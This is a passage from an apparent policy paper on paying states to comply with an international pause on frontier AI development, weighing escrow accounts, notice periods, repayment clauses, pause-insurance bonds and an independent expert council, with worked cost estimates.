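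Their model runs for a long but fixed period, whereas nobody would know how many years an AI fund had to cover. In the example, a deposit of $71.9 billion would have a 66 percent chance of lasting until the pause ended. Raising that chance to 90 percent would take about $206 billion, enough for 32 years of payments. Few legislatures would approve that much for a pause that might end in two years. The funders would also expect to get back any money left over, so they would still gain by ending the pause early.

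An escrow account is also only as independent as the country that holds it. In 2023 banks in Qatar received $6 billion of Iranian money from South Korea as part of a prisoner exchange between Iran and the United States. Iran could use the money only for humanitarian purposes, and the US Treasury reviewed each request, according to *U.S. and Qatar Deny Iran Access to $6 Billion From Prisoner Deal* (Crowley and Rappeport, 2023). That October the United States and Qatar agreed to deny Iran access, as officials in Washington examined Iran's support for Hamas. A Treasury official told lawmakers the money "isn't going anywhere anytime soon", according to *US, Qatar agree to prevent Iran from tapping $6 billion fund* (Bruce, Scott and colleagues, 2023).

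The United States had an unusual degree of control over that account. An AI fund could use banks in several countries and release money automatically once inspectors confirmed the recipient's compliance. The funders and host governments could still block payments if they acted together. Escrow would protect a recipient better against a missed budget vote than against a serious political dispute.

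### Notice and repayment

A minimum notice period for ending payments would give the recipient time to adapt or leave. Finke surveys the notice states must give to withdraw from treaties, which ranges from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. For an AI agreement, Finke recommends four months, because developers have built a frontier data centre in about that time. A longer period might let a state outside the agreement catch up while the members were still bound.

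A funder should have to give at least as much notice to stop paying as a recipient must give to withdraw. Otherwise, the recipient could be bound for months without pay. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must wait twelve months to leave, so if a funder could stop paying after four months, the state would go unpaid for at least eight.

But notice adds little to the value of a long promise. With the 5 percent yearly chance of political non-payment assumed earlier, two years' notice would raise the value of full payment in the slow case only from $77 billion to $84 billion. A funder willing to break its promise to pay might also break its promise to give notice. Keeping the final two years' payments in escrow would help, and the $20 billion deposit would be far cheaper than one covering the whole pause.

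To discourage recipients from leaving, the contract could require those that do to repay what they had received. The money would be hard to collect, as it would have been with Ecuador's certificates. Even if collection were certain, repayment could make hold-up worse. For the recipient that could recover $6 billion a year by leaving, that income would be worth $75 billion with 20 years of the pause left on average. After five years of full payments, it would have to repay $50 billion, so leaving would be worth only $25 billion. The funder could then cut its payment from $10 billion to just over $2 billion a year without losing the recipient.

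The contract could prevent this by cancelling the debt whenever the funders paid late or too little. Alternatively, it could drop repayment and take away only the leaver's future payments, as in the scheme by Gersbach and colleagues. That would deter leaving less if little money remained in the fund, but a recipient that the funders had stopped paying could leave without repaying anything.

### Insurance against a long pause

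The funders could pay private investors to bear some of the risk. Investors would buy bonds and leave the money in trust. If the pause ended within five years, they would get their money back with interest and keep a premium. If it lasted longer, the recipient would get the money.

Suppose the bonds pay $50 billion at the end of year five if the pause is still in force. The chance of that is 43 percent, so a fair premium would be about $18.5 billion today. Investors who put the chance of a slow pause at 70 percent would want about $24.5 billion. They would probably charge even more, because they could not spread the risk over many separate claims.

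Such bonds would create another group that gains if the pause ends early. Bondholders would save $50 billion if governments declared the pause over on the last day of year five. Paying the recipient in monthly instalments after year five would avoid a single large loss, but bondholders would still gain from a shorter pause. They could also lobby the governments that decide when it ends, whereas an earthquake insurer can't influence whether an earthquake happens.

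### Judges with no say over the money

States could ask an independent council of experts to decide whether developers had met the exit criteria. Its members would neither set nor receive compensation, and funders and recipients could not vote on its findings. This would remove the most direct way to profit from a false judgement about safety.

Governments might refuse to give a council that power. Finke points out that they may weigh mass unemployment against the danger of rogue AI differently from the experts, or accept more or less risk than the experts would. They could see a binding decision as a loss of sovereignty and decline to join. The council could instead rule on narrower technical questions, such as whether researchers had solved a list of problems agreed in advance, and let governments decide whether to resume development.

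That compromise would let governments ignore the experts for financial reasons, but only openly. The funders would gain less from this if they got unspent escrow back only when the council had confirmed that the technical criteria were met. If governments ended the pause without the council's approval, the money would go to safety research. Billions of the funders' dollars would then depend on the council's opinion, so its members would need long, fixed terms and protection from dismissal.

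### An illustration of a combined design

A contract could combine several of these remedies. The terms below show how they might fit together, and the years and sums are only examples.

- For the first five years, the recipient gets $10 billion a year from money that the funders deposit in escrow at the start.
- After that, the funders replenish the fund for three years at a time. They must vote two years before the money runs out, so a refusal gives the recipient two years' notice.
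- If the pause is still in force after eleven years, the recipient can claim a buyout of $60 billion, whether or not the funders renewed their payments. Private investors put this sum in trust at the start by buying bonds, and the funders pay them a premium for taking the risk.
- An independent council judges the technical exit criteria, and the rule above decides what happens to unspent escrow.

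If the probability that the funders renew is again 80 percent, the first term has an expected cost of $29.4 billion and the two replenishments add $12.1 billion. The buyout adds $12.5 billion at a fair premium, for a total of $54.0 billion. The recipient's expected loss is $17.9 billion, compared with $27.0 billion under replenishments alone. If the pause lasts eleven years, the recipient has a 64 percent chance of being paid in full throughout, instead of 51 percent.

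Payments to the recipient could never exceed $170 billion in cash, which gives finance ministries a maximum to publish. Because of this limit, the recipient would bear much of the cost of a very long pause. After eleven years its expected remaining loss would be about $124 billion, and the buyout would cover roughly half of that. A recipient might reasonably ask for more, and each extra $10 billion would add about $2 billion to the expected cost at the start.

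The buyout would also leave the recipient with no future payments to lose if it cheated. The fund could pay the buyout in instalments over several years, and stop them if inspectors found a secret programme but not if the pause ended. After the last instalment, only inspections and the treaty's penalties would discourage cheating.
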